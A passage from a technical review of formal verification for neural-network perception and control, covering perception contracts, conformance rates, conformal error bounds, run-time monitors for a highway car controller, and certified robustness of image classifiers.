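In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) trained a network to produce such sets directly and tested it on a real quadcopter. The quadcopter uses a camera to find a printed marker on a landing pad. For each estimate, the network outputs an ellipsoid that should contain the pad's true position. Training penalises ellipsoids that miss the true position or are needlessly large. The quadcopter lands if the ellipsoid fits inside a 10 × 10 × 5 cm target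 box. Otherwise it moves and measures again.

It landed safely in 10 of 10 attempts, compared with 1 of 10 for a version that used only its first estimate. That baseline is weak, and taking several measurements might alone have closed much of the gap. Still, this was a hardware test, which the lane-keeping and landing contracts lack.

Most of the error came from a delay between the camera and the motion-capture system that tracks the quadcopter. Sun and colleagues increased this delay by enlarging the camera's buffer, without retraining the network. As the buffer grew, the share of ellipsoids that missed the true position rose from 0.19% at the original setting to 0.93%, 2.05%, 4.07% and 11.05%. Changing this one software setting undermined the contract, though the network kept producing ellipsoids as before.

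*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026; draft online by September 2024) uses inverse contracts to correct perception while a car is driving. In the CARLA driving simulator, the car follows another vehicle and keeps to its lane. For each estimate, a network whose weights are random variables produces a sample of possible true states. The system picks the riskiest of these, for example the one in which the vehicle ahead is closest, and the controller acts as if it were true.

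Miao and colleagues tested 54 scenarios combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. All 54 were safe with perfect perception, but only the nine in clear weather were safe with real perception. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe. Those 33 runs took only 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception, so the car was not simply braking all the time.

They attribute the 12 remaining failures to non-conformance, because the true state lay outside the inferred set. This is likely to be part of the explanation. But on test data the inferred set contained the true state only 91.2% of the time, so the same thing presumably happened in some of the rescued runs as well. The controller also made a large difference:

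| Steering controller | Unsafe scenarios rescued |
|---|---|
| Simplified kinematic control | 15 of 15 |
| Stanley | 12 of 15 |
| Pure pursuit | 6 of 15 |

The safety proof also assumes that an action that is safe in the riskiest state is safe in every less risky one. This is reasonable for braking, since braking hard enough for a vehicle 10 m ahead is also enough for one 20 m ahead. But it may not hold for steering, even with perfect conformance. If the inferred set includes positions near both edges of the lane, steering right keeps a car at the left edge in the lane but pushes a car at the right edge out.

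### What a conformance rate below 100% does to the proof

The theorem behind perception contracts assumes that every estimate conforms to the contract. In the 30 simulated landings, 410 of 30,000 estimates did not, or about 14 per landing. This assumption was therefore false in the environments that DaRePC accepted, so strictly speaking the theorem does not establish whether the aircraft is safe there.

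All 30 landings succeeded anyway. An estimate outside a fitted ball can still be harmless, and one bad estimate among a thousand has little time to push an aircraft off course. But when estimates fall outside the ball, the evidence for safety comes from these landings, not the proof. Thirty successes in thirty attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of nearly 10%.

If a landing involves 1,000 estimates and on average at most one estimate in 100,000 violates the contract, then at least 99% of landings contain no violation, and the proof applies to them. This holds even if the errors come in clusters. To establish such a rate with 99.9% confidence, a tester would need to check about 690,000 independent samples, which a simulator could provide, and find no violations. But the measured violation rate is 1.4%, more than a thousand times higher.

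Better solvers would help somewhat, because with tighter bounds on the reachable states, a proof can succeed with larger sets M(x), and more of the real estimates then conform. Better solvers cannot help with an estimate that really would steer the car out of its lane, because no correct contract can include it.

Proponents are generally open about the guarantee being conditional. Hsieh and colleagues describe their method as a pragmatic path, since proving that a contract covers a real perception system is at least as hard as verifying the network itself. Astorga and colleagues call a contract a conjecture about why the system stays safe, which gains credibility as more data agree with it. That is a fair description, but accounts of the work tend to omit the condition. Nautilus, a science magazine, reported that Mitra's team had proved the safety of lane tracking for cars and of landing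 systems for aircraft. The team proved only that these systems are safe if perception conforms to the contract, and its own tests show that perception sometimes doesn't.

### Who chooses the environments

A conformance rate also depends on which conditions people sample and how often. Miao and colleagues assume that experts will name the environmental factors that matter most. The lane-keeping studies used three types of road and two kinds of lighting. The published landing analysis varied only ambient light and the sun's angle, although Yangge Li and colleagues say they did a similar analysis for fog and rain. No combination of light and sun angle represents a runway with some of its markings covered by rubber deposits.

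Even with the factors fixed, the results depend on how they are sampled. The same drone contract had a conformance rate of 72.4% on the samples used to build it and 93.6% during simulated flights. The sampling was harsher than the flights here, which is the safer direction for an error, but nothing guarantees that it will be. An early version of the lane-keeping work, *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021), acknowledges that it may be complicated to argue about which conditions are more likely in the real world.

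Proponents have several replies. Hsieh and colleagues note that engineers could collect samples with the real vehicle, at a higher cost. Astorga and colleagues suggest driving where there are enough sensors to measure the car's true position, and checking each estimate against the contract. This can reveal errors that would be missed by only watching whether the car stays in its lane. In one of their examples, LaneNet mistook a three-lane road for a two-lane one. The mistake would have violated the safety condition only at higher speed, but the contract check flagged it at low speed too. Yangge Li and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees do not apply if conditions change after testing, and call for methods to detect such changes. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) treats the check in a new environment as a separate problem from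 the proof.

The best reply is probably DaRePC's record at finding bad conditions. In the environments it removed, 8 of 10 landings and 19 of 20 drone flights failed, so an engineer could use it to decide when not to fly, even without trusting the proof. But it can only search among the factors someone chose to vary, and the images in both studies came from simulators.

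## Measuring whether a proof's assumptions hold: the mountain-car and highway studies

A conformance rate describes only the conditions under which it was measured. Before a machine moves to new conditions, engineers can collect data there and compare the data with the model used in the proof. They can also have the machine check the proof's assumptions while it runs.

### An interval model of the mountain car

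In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) measure whether a proof's assumptions hold before deployment. One of their two test systems is the mountain car, a standard benchmark in which a car with a weak engine must back up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the opposite one. Its position ranges from −1.2 to 0.6 and its velocity from −0.07 to 0.07. A neural network estimates the position from a noisy image. A controller network uses this estimate and the true velocity to decide whether to push the car left, right or not at all.

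Păsăreanu and colleagues gave each of TaxiNet's mistakes a single probability. Peper and colleagues use a range instead, because a limited number of images cannot settle the exact value:

1. Divide the positions and velocities into 1,008 tiles, and the position errors into bins 0.1 wide.
2. Put the car in each tile, take 100 noisy images and count how often each error occurs.
3. Turn each count into a confidence interval for the error's true probability.
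4. Use the controller and the equations of motion to work out which tiles the car could reach next after each estimate.
5. Run a probabilistic model checker, which assumes the worst probabilities the intervals allow and the worst next tile, and computes the lowest chance of success.

The resulting model is an interval Markov decision process. Let E be the environment in which the engineers collected the data, and φ the property, here that the car reaches the goal within 200 steps. If α is the chance that the intervals miss the true probabilities, and β is the model checker's upper bound on the chance of failure, then

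Pr over datasets [ Pr over runs in E (φ holds) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − α.

For a new environment E′, the engineers collect new data and compute γ, the chance that the error probabilities in E′ lie outside the intervals. The guarantee becomes

Pr given the new data [ Pr over runs in E′ (φ holds) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − γ.

The confidence level α does not appear in this formula. If the probabilities in E′ lie inside the intervals, the bound holds in E′ even if the intervals do not contain the true probabilities in E.

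A simplified example shows how the estimate of γ works. Suppose the network is right on 90 of 100 images in one tile, so the 95% interval for its true success rate is 82.4% to 95.1%. The engineers then take 50 images in the new environment. If they initially treat every success rate as equally likely, the new data give these results:

| Correct estimates in 50 new images | Chance that the new success rate lies in the interval |
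|---|---|
| 45 | 87% |
| 40 | 28% |
| 30 | less than 0.1% |

Peper and colleagues do this for every tile and use the median as 1 − γ.

### Matched and shifted environments

Peper and colleagues compared matched and shifted environments on their other test system, which has no images. An agent crosses a 12 × 12 square towards a target at (10, 10) and must come within 2 units of it in 100 steps without hitting the far walls. The agent knows its own position but has only noisy estimates of the target's. They shifted the environment by adding a constant offset to these estimates.

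| | Matched (4 datasets) | Shifted (10 environments) |
|---|---|---|
| Offset | 0 | 2.45 to 3.00 |
| Successful runs | 100% | 50.5% at the smallest offset, 2.5% at the largest |
| 1 − γ | 0.65 to 0.78 | 0.0000 |

The method perfectly separated environments inside the model from those outside it, but the test was easy. Peper and colleagues left out offsets between 0 and 2.45 because they could not conclusively label those environments as either. At the smallest nonzero offset they kept, the agent already failed half the time, so counting failures would also have revealed the mismatch. Smaller offsets, which cause fewer failures, would have been a better test.

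The median also weakens the guarantee. The theorem needs the new probabilities to lie inside the intervals in every tile, but with a median of 0.7, about half the tiles have lower confidence. Peper and colleagues chose the median because tiles with little data lower the minimum. Even the minimum would not be enough, because the method treats each tile separately, so the chance that the condition holds in every tile is the product of the individual chances. With 576 tiles at 99% each, it is about 0.3%. The confidence level α seems to have a similar problem, since the method corrects for the number of possible estimates in a tile but not for the number of tiles. A value of 1 − γ near zero is a useful warning, but a value of 0.7 does not mean that the guarantee has a 70% chance of holding.

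Loose bounds are a problem here too. The agent succeeded in every run in the matched environment, but the model checker could prove a lower bound of only 3.6% on its chance of success with tiles 1 unit wide, and 69.5% with tiles 0.75 units wide. Choosing a smaller α widens the intervals, which raises 1 − γ but weakens the bound on success.

For the mountain car, Peper and colleagues proved a chance of success of at least 99.91% from two states near the goal, which is at position 0.45. In one, the car is at position 0.2 and moving right at top speed. Under the benchmark's usual equations, it reaches the goal within five steps even if the controller pushes it backwards at every step. The bound would therefore hold with almost any perception network, so it is nearly vacuous. A bound for a start in the valley would be much more informative, but Peper and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard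 to keep this car's model both small and tight.

### Conformal bounds on perception error

Reachability analysis needs a bound on the perception error, which conformal prediction can compute from data. If N recorded errors and one future error are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution, the future error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all N + 1 errors. So with probability at least 1 − α, it is no larger than the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest recorded error. With 99 recorded errors and α = 0.05, the bound is the 95th smallest.

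Errors within a single run depend on one another, so the method needs one number per run, such as the largest error. But a single bound for the whole run is very loose if perception is much worse in some places than in others. In *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) therefore divide the states into M regions and compute a bound for each. Each bound can fail with probability at most α/M, so the probability that any of them fails is at most α. A search program chooses the borders between regions. The best version gives most weight to errors early in the run, because these have the most time to grow.

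They tested this on the mountain car with 4,000 simulated runs, using 500 to choose the regions, 1,500 to set the bounds and 2,000 to check them. With seven regions and α = 0.05, each bound is about the tenth-largest of 1,500 recorded maxima. Verisig, the tool from the racing-car study, then computed the reachable sets:

| Type of bound on perception error | Largest width of the reachable set |
|---|---|
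| One bound for all states | 0.939 |
| Bounds that vary with time | 0.225 |
| Seven regions of equal size | 0.203 |
| Seven regions chosen by the search | 0.115 |

The best version halved the width compared with time-based bounds, but took about five times as long to compute.

In later work on statistical bounds, Geng and colleagues extended the method to two-dimensional regions and let the failure probability differ between regions. The improvement depended heavily on the system. For the mountain car, the total width of the reachable sets fell by 21%, from 5.508 to 4.360. For a simulated racing car, the total area fell by only 0.5%, from 2.469 to 2.456 m², although the proved distance from the walls rose from 19.8 to 21.0 cm.

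The solver's settings made a much larger difference for the racing car. Verisig has to follow many possible paths separately, and Geng and colleagues limited their number by merging similar ones. With a limit of 25 paths, the area was 3.885 m² and the proved distance from the walls was 9 cm. With a limit of 300, the area fell to 2.456 m² and the distance rose to 21 cm, but the computation took 213 hours instead of 49.

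All these bounds need exchangeable runs, which in practice means that future runs must have the same distribution of starting states, the same controller and the same kind of image noise as the recorded ones. Both papers describe the mountain-car test as a distribution shift because the images were blurred and the perception network was trained only on changes in contrast. The runs that set the bounds also had blurred images, so the test shows that the method can handle a network working outside its training conditions as long as engineers have recorded runs in those conditions. If the blur later changes, the guarantee no longer applies. Waite and colleagues leave the step from a simulator to a deployed system to future work.

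A 95% guarantee also allows one run in twenty to leave the reachable set. Engineers would need about seven million recorded runs to reduce that rate to one in a million with seven regions.

### Paired runs in simulation and reality

Another option is to measure the sim-to-real gap, the difference between a system's behaviour in its simulator and in reality. In 2022, roboticists estimated it by running the same task in the simulator and on the real machine. In a simple version, engineers make N independent pairs of runs and record the largest difference within each pair. With confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N, at most a fraction ε of future pairs will differ by more than the largest difference across all N pairs. For example, 300 pairs give 95% confidence that at most 1% of future pairs will exceed that difference. The engineers can then add a disturbance of the same size to the model before they verify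 it.

This estimates the unknown modelling error, but the real runs must represent the conditions of use. If the racing-car team had recorded its pairs with the reflective surfaces covered, the estimated gap would have been much too small for the uncovered hallway.

### A highway proof and the simulator that did not match it

Monitoring during operation needs a condition that the machine can check quickly. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, derived one from a proof about a car on a single-lane highway with another car ahead or behind. The organisers of a case-study challenge had supplied a written specification and the simulator highway-env. Prebet and colleagues modelled the specification in differential dynamic logic, which Teuber and colleagues used for aircraft, and proved that the cars never collide, however long the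 trip.

Suppose the controlled car is behind, at position x_e with speed v_e, and the other car is at x_o with speed v_o. Let L be the length of a car, b the weakest braking the controlled car can count on, and B the strongest braking the other car can manage. The proof requires the cars to start at least L apart, with

x_e + v_e²/(2b) + L < x_o + v_o²/(2B).

This means that if both cars brake now, the controlled car will stop at least a car length behind the other. The controller makes a new decision at least every T seconds. It may choose any acceleration that still leaves enough room to brake at the next decision, and otherwise it must brake.

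For example, let both cars travel at 20 m/s, with L = 5 m, b = 4 m/s², B = 5 m/s² and T = 1 s. The controlled car needs 50 m to stop and the other needs 40 m. The proof then allows each action only above a certain distance between the cars' positions:

| Action for the next second | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| Brake | 15 m |
| Hold speed | 35 m |
| Accelerate at 5 m/s² | 66 m |

A neural network chooses among these three kinds of action. Prebet and colleagues used the tool ModelPlex to turn the proved controller into a formula that tests whether an action is allowed. A run-time monitor applies the formula to the network's choice and brakes if the choice fails. A shield instead picks the allowed action that the network scores highest. As in the aircraft work, a verifier can also check before deployment whether the network's choice satisfies the formula in every possible state. If it does,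 the car needs no monitor.

The proof did not apply to the networks that came with the challenge, because the simulator did not follow the specification. In the specification, "brake" always slows a moving car. In the simulator's default settings, "brake" lowers a target speed by 5 m/s, and a simple controller then adjusts the car's speed towards that target. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would therefore accelerate to 15 m/s on "brake".

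Prebet and colleagues changed this setting and trained a new network, but other mismatches remained. The simulated cars ahead rarely braked hard. The controlled car could always brake at full strength in training, while the specification allows weaker brakes. The training runs also seem to have started from a narrow range of situations.

The next test of the network consisted of 1,000 runs in which the car ahead made an emergency stop and the controlled car had only its weakest brakes. Every run started in a state from which, according to the proof, a crash is avoidable. The network crashed in 99.6% of them. With either the monitor or the shield, there were no crashes. This is the worst case the specification allows, so 99.6% is not an estimate of the crash rate in ordinary traffic. But the proof has to cover this case, which the training had hardly included.

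A second network, trained with more emergency stops, had no crashes in 1,000 such tests. The verifier still found 11,059 regions of states where the network broke the rule. Simulations from these regions produced 4,852 crashes with the default car ahead and 8,713 with a braking car ahead. This is good evidence for exact verification, since the 1,000 tests missed thousands of failures.

In 221 of these simulations, the car crashed even when it braked immediately, which the theorem rules out. Prebet and colleagues traced this to the simulator, which moves the cars in short time steps and so only approximates continuous motion. With shorter steps, these crashes disappeared. In this case the proof's model was more accurate than the simulator, so a mismatch between the two does not by itself show which is wrong. Prebet and colleagues trusted their model because the written specification supported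 it, and they note that other projects may have no such specification.

The shield normally also checks whether the surroundings behave as the proof assumes. The simulator differed from the model so often that this check would have switched the shield off in most states. Prebet and colleagues therefore kept only the test of whether the current state is in the set the proof covers. They also had to widen the speed limits in this test, because the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside them, which would have stopped the shield from intervening. Their claim that crashes are provably avoided holds only where the simulator follows the model. Elsewhere, the evidence is that no crashes occurred in 1,000 runs, which is compatible with a crash rate of up to about 0.3%.

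The proof and the monitor also assume that the positions and speeds of both cars are known exactly. A real car would have to estimate them, which would raise all the difficulties found in the camera and laser studies.

### Combining monitors for several assumptions

Some assumptions cannot be checked with a simple formula because the system cannot observe them directly. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) estimates the probability that each assumption holds and combines the estimates. In its studies, one monitor estimates whether the system is in a state that the proof covers. Another checks whether recent sensor readings fit the model of motion and noise.

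If safety follows when assumptions A₁ and A₂ both hold, and the monitors output M₁ and M₂, the simplest combination is

M_C = M₁ × M₂.

If two monitors output 0.9 and 0.8, the combined confidence is their product, 0.72. This is exact if the assumptions are independent and each monitor is perfectly calibrated, meaning that an assumption holds in 80% of the cases where its monitor outputs 0.8. Ruchkin and colleagues adjust each monitor on recorded data to bring it closer to perfect calibration.

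They also prove a limit on the combined monitor's average calibration error, which is the average gap between its confidence and how often both assumptions hold. If the individual monitors' largest calibration errors are e₁ and e₂, the limit is the larger of 4e₁e₂ and

√(Var M₁ · Var M₂) + e₁ + e₂ + e₁e₂.

The theorem also requires some independence conditions. For the mountain car, the measured e₁ and e₂ were 0.157 and 0.322, so the theorem's limit on the error is at least 0.53, while the measured error was 0.087. The theorem therefore gives little practical assurance here, and the measurements matter more.

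Ruchkin and colleagues tested the monitors on the mountain car and on an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. The table gives the average gap between a monitor's confidence and the actual rate of safe outcomes:

| Monitor | Mountain car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| M₁ alone | 0.285 | 0.111 |
| M₂ alone | 0.241 | 0.239 |
| Product | 0.129 | 0.107 |
| Weighted average | 0.223 | 0.188 |

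The product roughly halved the error for the mountain car. For the underwater vehicle, it was hardly better than M₁ alone, and the difference was well within the variation between test runs. The product was also sometimes overconfident. When Ruchkin and colleagues grouped the predictions by confidence, the worst group on each system was safe about 18 percentage points less often than predicted. Squaring the product removed this overconfidence for the underwater vehicle but barely reduced it for the mountain car, and it increased the average error on both.

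If the assumptions are dependent, multiplying their probabilities can give too low or too high an estimate of how often both hold. When each holds 90% of the time, the product is 81%, but both actually hold 90% of the time if they always fail together and 80% if they never do. The product is therefore too cautious in the first case and slightly too high in the second. Ruchkin and colleagues write that assuming independence is cautious unless the assumptions share a cause of failure, but this arithmetic suggests that a shared cause usually makes the product more cautious.

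A more serious problem is that a fault absent from the data used to adjust the monitors could cause errors in them, as the yellow lines did in the runway detector. A system can also stay safe when an assumption fails, so Ruchkin and colleagues can treat confidence in the assumptions as an estimate of safety only if violations usually lead to failure.

### Why a monitor needs a safe fallback

An alarm prevents a crash only if the machine can still do something safe. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest switching to a backup controller, making a recovery manoeuvre or asking a person for help. Each takes time, so the alarm has to come early enough for the response to work.

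The highway monitor handles this well because its formula includes the fallback. It rejects any action that would leave too little room to brake at the next decision. If a car starts too close to the one ahead, no monitor can prevent a collision, and the theorem excludes such starts.

The fallback must also work in the conditions that made the original proof fail. If a car's camera has failed, a backup controller that uses the same camera will not help. In the highway example, suppose the controlled car's worn brakes can slow it at only 2 m/s² instead of 4. At 20 m/s it now needs 100 m to stop. With 36 m between the cars, the monitor still lets it hold its speed for another second, because the formula still uses 4 m/s². If the car ahead then brakes at full strength, the monitor correctly triggers braking, but the controlled car cannot stop in time.

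## Image classifiers: pixel perturbations and real changes in images

The highway proof involved only the positions and speeds of two cars, so Prebet and colleagues could write down every situation it covered. An image classifier receives thousands of pixel values, and nobody can define which combinations show a dog, so people usually prove local robustness instead.

### Robustness in an L∞ ball

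The input region for local robustness contains every image within ε of a photograph x₀ in L∞ distance, which is the largest difference in any single pixel value. This region is the L∞ ball of radius ε. Let y₀ be the correct label of x₀, and let f(x)[j] be the network's score for class j. The network is locally robust at x₀ if

f(x)[y₀] − f(x)[j] > 0 for every x in the ball and every other class j.

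A verifier proves this by showing that the smallest such difference is positive. Researchers compare networks by certified accuracy, the share of test images for which a verifier can prove robustness (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*).

The property needs only a photograph x₀, its label and a radius. A person has already labelled x₀, and the property assumes that the label holds for every image in the ball. The ball also suits solvers because it is a box, with separate lower and upper limits for each pixel value, and methods such as interval arithmetic start from boxes.

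The assumption that a perturbed input keeps its original label can be wrong. *Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Control Systems* (Liu, 2023) describes a network that predicts from a person's movements whether they are reaching for something or assembling it. A slightly different movement can mean a different intention. Ordinary training gave 81.6% accuracy. Training on altered movements with their original labels lowered this to 58.5%, but having people check those labels raised it to 92.0%. The assumption is much safer for photographs and small perturbation radii.

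### What the ball leaves out and what it contains

A common choice is ε = 8/255, which lets each pixel value move by 8 levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Suppose a 32 × 32 image has a sharp edge between a dark area at level 40 and a bright area at level 200. Ordinary changes take it far outside the ball:

| Change | Largest change in a pixel value | Multiple of ε |
|---|---|---|
| The image shifts by one pixel | 200 to 40 (160 levels) | 20 |
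| The image rotates by 2° | 200 to 116 (84 levels) | about 10 |
| A shadow removes 20% of the light | 200 to 160 (40 levels) | 5 |

In the rotation example, the edge is 15 pixels from the centre and points towards it. Rotating the image by 2° (0.035 radians) moves the edge sideways by 0.52 pixels, so the pixel beside it becomes a blend of bright and dark. The image stays in the ball only if the edge moves by at most 8/160 = 0.05 pixels, which allows a rotation of about 0.2°.

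The ball also contains a vast number of images that no camera will ever take. A colour image of this size has 3,072 pixel values, and each can take 17 levels, so the ball contains 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, images. A camera that took a billion pictures a second for the age of the universe would take fewer than 10²⁷. Brightening or darkening the whole image evenly produces only 17 of the images in the ball. In nearly all the others, each value changes independently of its neighbours, which looks like faint static and resembles camera noise.

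These improbable images matter if an opponent chooses the input. Someone who can edit the file that a face-recognition system receives can set every pixel separately, and will look for the worst image in the ball, however unlikely it is in nature. In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) want verification to move beyond such balls but accept that they are useful against malicious threats. Exact verification is especially valuable here because programs that search for harmful images can miss them.

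The proof covers only changes that stay inside the ball. An opponent might keep changes that small if a person inspects the images, since large changes would be visible. But a sticker on a road sign changes some pixels by far more than 8 levels, so the proof does not cover it.

### Input regions closer to real changes

For natural changes, engineers can define the input region by the change itself. To cover rotations of up to 2°, they put a function that rotates x₀ by an angle t in front of the network and have the verifier check every t from −2° to 2°. The region then has one dimension instead of 3,072 and contains no images with random pixel noise. Lighting changes work the same way, with a function that multiplies every pixel value by a factor.

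When a specification uses a formula to describe a real change in an image, the modelling error is the difference between the formula's result and the real change. A program that rotates a photograph has to fill in the corners, where a tilted camera would record the actual scene. A single brightness factor describes a dimmer lamp fairly well, but not a shadow that falls across half an object.

Camera-motion models replace the flat photograph with a three-dimensional scene. The MetaRoom benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues include in the 2026 competition, represents a room as a dense cloud of points and computes what a camera would see from nearby positions. This can reproduce perspective, including which objects hide others, but it doesn't cover people walking through the room or, presumably, changes in lighting.

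These are the movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre mentioned earlier. A robot travelling at 10 cm per second moves that far in a tenth of a millisecond. Engineers could combine small proofs, but they would need 500 to cover one centimetre.

The benchmark also turns each movement back into a box, probably because most tools accept boxes. For each of the 5,376 pixel values, the box spans the lowest to the highest value reached during the movement, and the verifier checks every combination. The box therefore includes images that mix pixels from different camera positions, which no camera could take, even though the model of motion is realistic.

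Fog and snow have no simple formula, so Wu and colleagues learn the region from pairs of clean and changed images. They train a conditional variational autoencoder, a kind of generative model that describes each change by a short list of numbers z. For an image x, the learned perturbation set is

S(x) = { G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ },

where G is the generator, and the networks μ and σ set the centre and scale of the changes for that image. As in the taxiing proof, the verifier analyses the generator and the classifier as one network.

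Wu and colleagues applied this to an ordinary digit classifier and an ordinary photo classifier, with 100 correctly classified images for each type of change and 20 minutes per proof. The table shows how many images they certified:

| Change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, digits | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| Rotation, digits | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Shear (slanting), digits | 76 | 4 | 0 |
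| Blur, photos | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| Fog, photos | 84 | 64 | 11 |

These guarantees are hard to interpret outside the model. The radius δ has no physical unit, so "fog up to 0.2" does not correspond to a visibility in metres, and because of σ(x), the same δ represents different amounts of change for different images. A theorem gives some reassurance by showing that, under favourable training conditions, a real changed image will, with high probability, be within a small distance of a generated one. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) still relies on that result. But the verifier checks the generated image, not the real one nearby, and Wu and colleagues concede that the conditions may not hold in practice. They want people to inspect the generated images and the counterexamples.

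Despite the paper's title, a program produced the shifts in these experiments. This is a reasonable way to test the method, but it doesn't show how well a generator would learn fog from real photographs. Matching clear and foggy photographs of the same scene are expensive to collect.

### Accuracy lost to the solver and to real changes

In the one direct comparison that Wu and colleagues made, robustness to small pixel changes carried over only partly to other changes. They trained digit classifiers in several ways and tested them on slanted digits from the generator. Ordinary training gave 97.9% accuracy on normal digits and 71.6% on slanted ones. Adversarial training, which uses the most harmful small pixel changes the trainer can find, gave 97.0% and 79.5%, making the drop in accuracy about a third smaller. Training with examples of the slant itself gave 97.2% and 96.5%.

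This is fairly weak evidence about photographs in bad weather. It dates from 2022 and covers only one kind of change to handwritten digits. Adversarial training also does not guarantee robustness within the perturbation ball, so a certified network might do better or worse.

Traffic signs give a less artificial example of a shift. The 2026 competition includes networks from 2023 that were trained on German signs, and their robustness properties cover only small pixel changes to three images per network. The best of these networks recognised 96.45% of German test signs, 88.17% of Belgian signs and 81.50% of Chinese signs. The Belgian and Chinese tests include only the classes that also exist in the German set, 23 and 15 respectively, so the three tests differ in their classes as well as their country. The networks also had no special training for robustness, so the figures measure the drop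 in accuracy under a shift, not whether ball robustness reduces it.

The clearest comparison of the effect of an imprecise solver comes from De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023). In *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, they checked the same networks with a branch-and-bound verifier and with faster, looser bounds. The newer *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) compares BICCOS, the latest branch-and-bound method, with ERAN, an older tool that relies on relaxed bounds. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and MNIST is a set of handwritten digits.

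| What changes | What the percentages measure | Before | After | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BICCOS to ERAN, CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | certified accuracy | 54.5% | 38.0% | 16.5 |
| Branch and bound to looser bounds, CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | certified accuracy | 63.78% | 52.37% | 11.4 |
| The same, CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | certified accuracy | 35.27% | 34.02% | 1.3 |
| The same, MNIST, ε = 0.1 | certified accuracy | 98.43% | 96.37% | 2.1 |
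| German to Belgian signs | ordinary accuracy | 96.45% | 88.17% | 8.3 |
| German to Chinese signs | ordinary accuracy | 96.45% | 81.50% | 15.0 |
| Normal to slanted digits, adversarial training | ordinary accuracy | 97.0% | 79.5% | 17.5 |

The losses overlap in size but differ in kind. A looser solver certifies fewer images but doesn't change the network's answers, whereas lower accuracy on Chinese signs means that more of the answers are wrong. Certified accuracy also requires the right answer at every point in a region, while the shift figures are averages over samples, so a worst-case measure of the same shift would show a larger loss.

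The networks and datasets differ too, and the amount of slant, like ε, was a choice. The comparison on digits is the closest to fair, since both losses are on MNIST. There the loss from the slant is about eight times the loss from the looser solver, but a gentler slant would have caused a smaller loss.

The solver's loss can also be large. On De Palma and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, plain interval arithmetic certified no images at ε = 2/255. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) uses ℓ₂ balls, which limit the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. On one digit classifier, a leading branch-and-bound method certified no images in about five minutes per image, while a better relaxation certified 79.5%, close to the upper bound of 84%. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026), a further improvement to that relaxation beat branch and bound with a 150-second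 limit. For ℓ₂ balls, a complete verifier that runs out of time can certify far fewer images than a good incomplete one.

Some networks are also still hard to rank because solvers are imprecise. In the competition benchmark whose timeouts the opening section described, one CIFAR-10 network has a certified accuracy of 66.04% at ε = 2/255, with 6.58% of images undecided. A wider version has a certified accuracy of 60.28%, with 14.33% undecided. With unlimited time, the first could reach at most 72.6% and the second 74.6%, so the wider network may be more robust despite its lower score.

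More compute often makes little difference, however. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image, they found the same best trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy. For one training method, the shorter limit reduced total verification time from 1,311 hours to 208. They recommend designing networks that can be verified by verifiers that use little compute.

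Training a network to be robust in a larger ball can make it less accurate on unchanged images. In the competition benchmark, the standard network trained for ε = 2/255 classifies 83.54% of unchanged CIFAR-10 images correctly, while the one trained for ε = 8/255 classifies 57.19% correctly. If users are mainly concerned about shadows or camera movement, the second network is 26 points less accurate and its guarantee doesn't cover those changes.

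### Images far from any known image

Cordeiro and colleagues pointed out that regions around known images can miss inputs that a network will receive. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, consider this highly likely because such regions cover the input space only sparsely. With ε = 8/255, a new photograph falls outside a region if even one pixel value differs by nine levels from the known image, so practically every new photograph will be outside all the regions.

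A statistical argument partly answers this objection. If the test images are a fair sample of future images, a certified accuracy of 66% suggests that the network will also be correct and provably robust on about 66% of future images. This assumes that conditions do not change, which is the point in doubt. The test images are often not a fair sample either, because researchers commonly use them to choose training settings. When Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings on separate images, the results on the test images were always worse.

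Global specifications cover every possible input. The obvious version requires any two images within ε of each other to get the same label, but no useful classifier can satisfy it. With ε = 8/255, any image can be turned into any other in at most 32 steps of size ε or less. If the label can't change at any step, every image must have the same label.

Boetius and Leue describe several ways around this. One limits how much the scores may change between nearby images, so the label can still switch where two scores are almost equal. A Lipschitz condition similarly requires the change in the scores to be at most K times the change in the image. Another adds the answer "not robust here" and requires nearby images to get the same label unless at least one of them gets that answer.

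These are hyperproperties, which compare several runs of the same network. To check one with an ordinary verifier, Boetius and Leue place two copies of the network side by side. A small hand-built network supplies every pair of nearby images, and another tests whether the two outputs are acceptable. The verifier then analyses all of this as a single network.

This requires a larger network and a much larger input region, because a global property covers the full range of every pixel. Solver precision therefore matters more than it does for small perturbation balls. *E-Globe* (2026) reports that, in tests on ten images of digits, fast bounds became much looser as the radius grew from 0.01 to 0.1.

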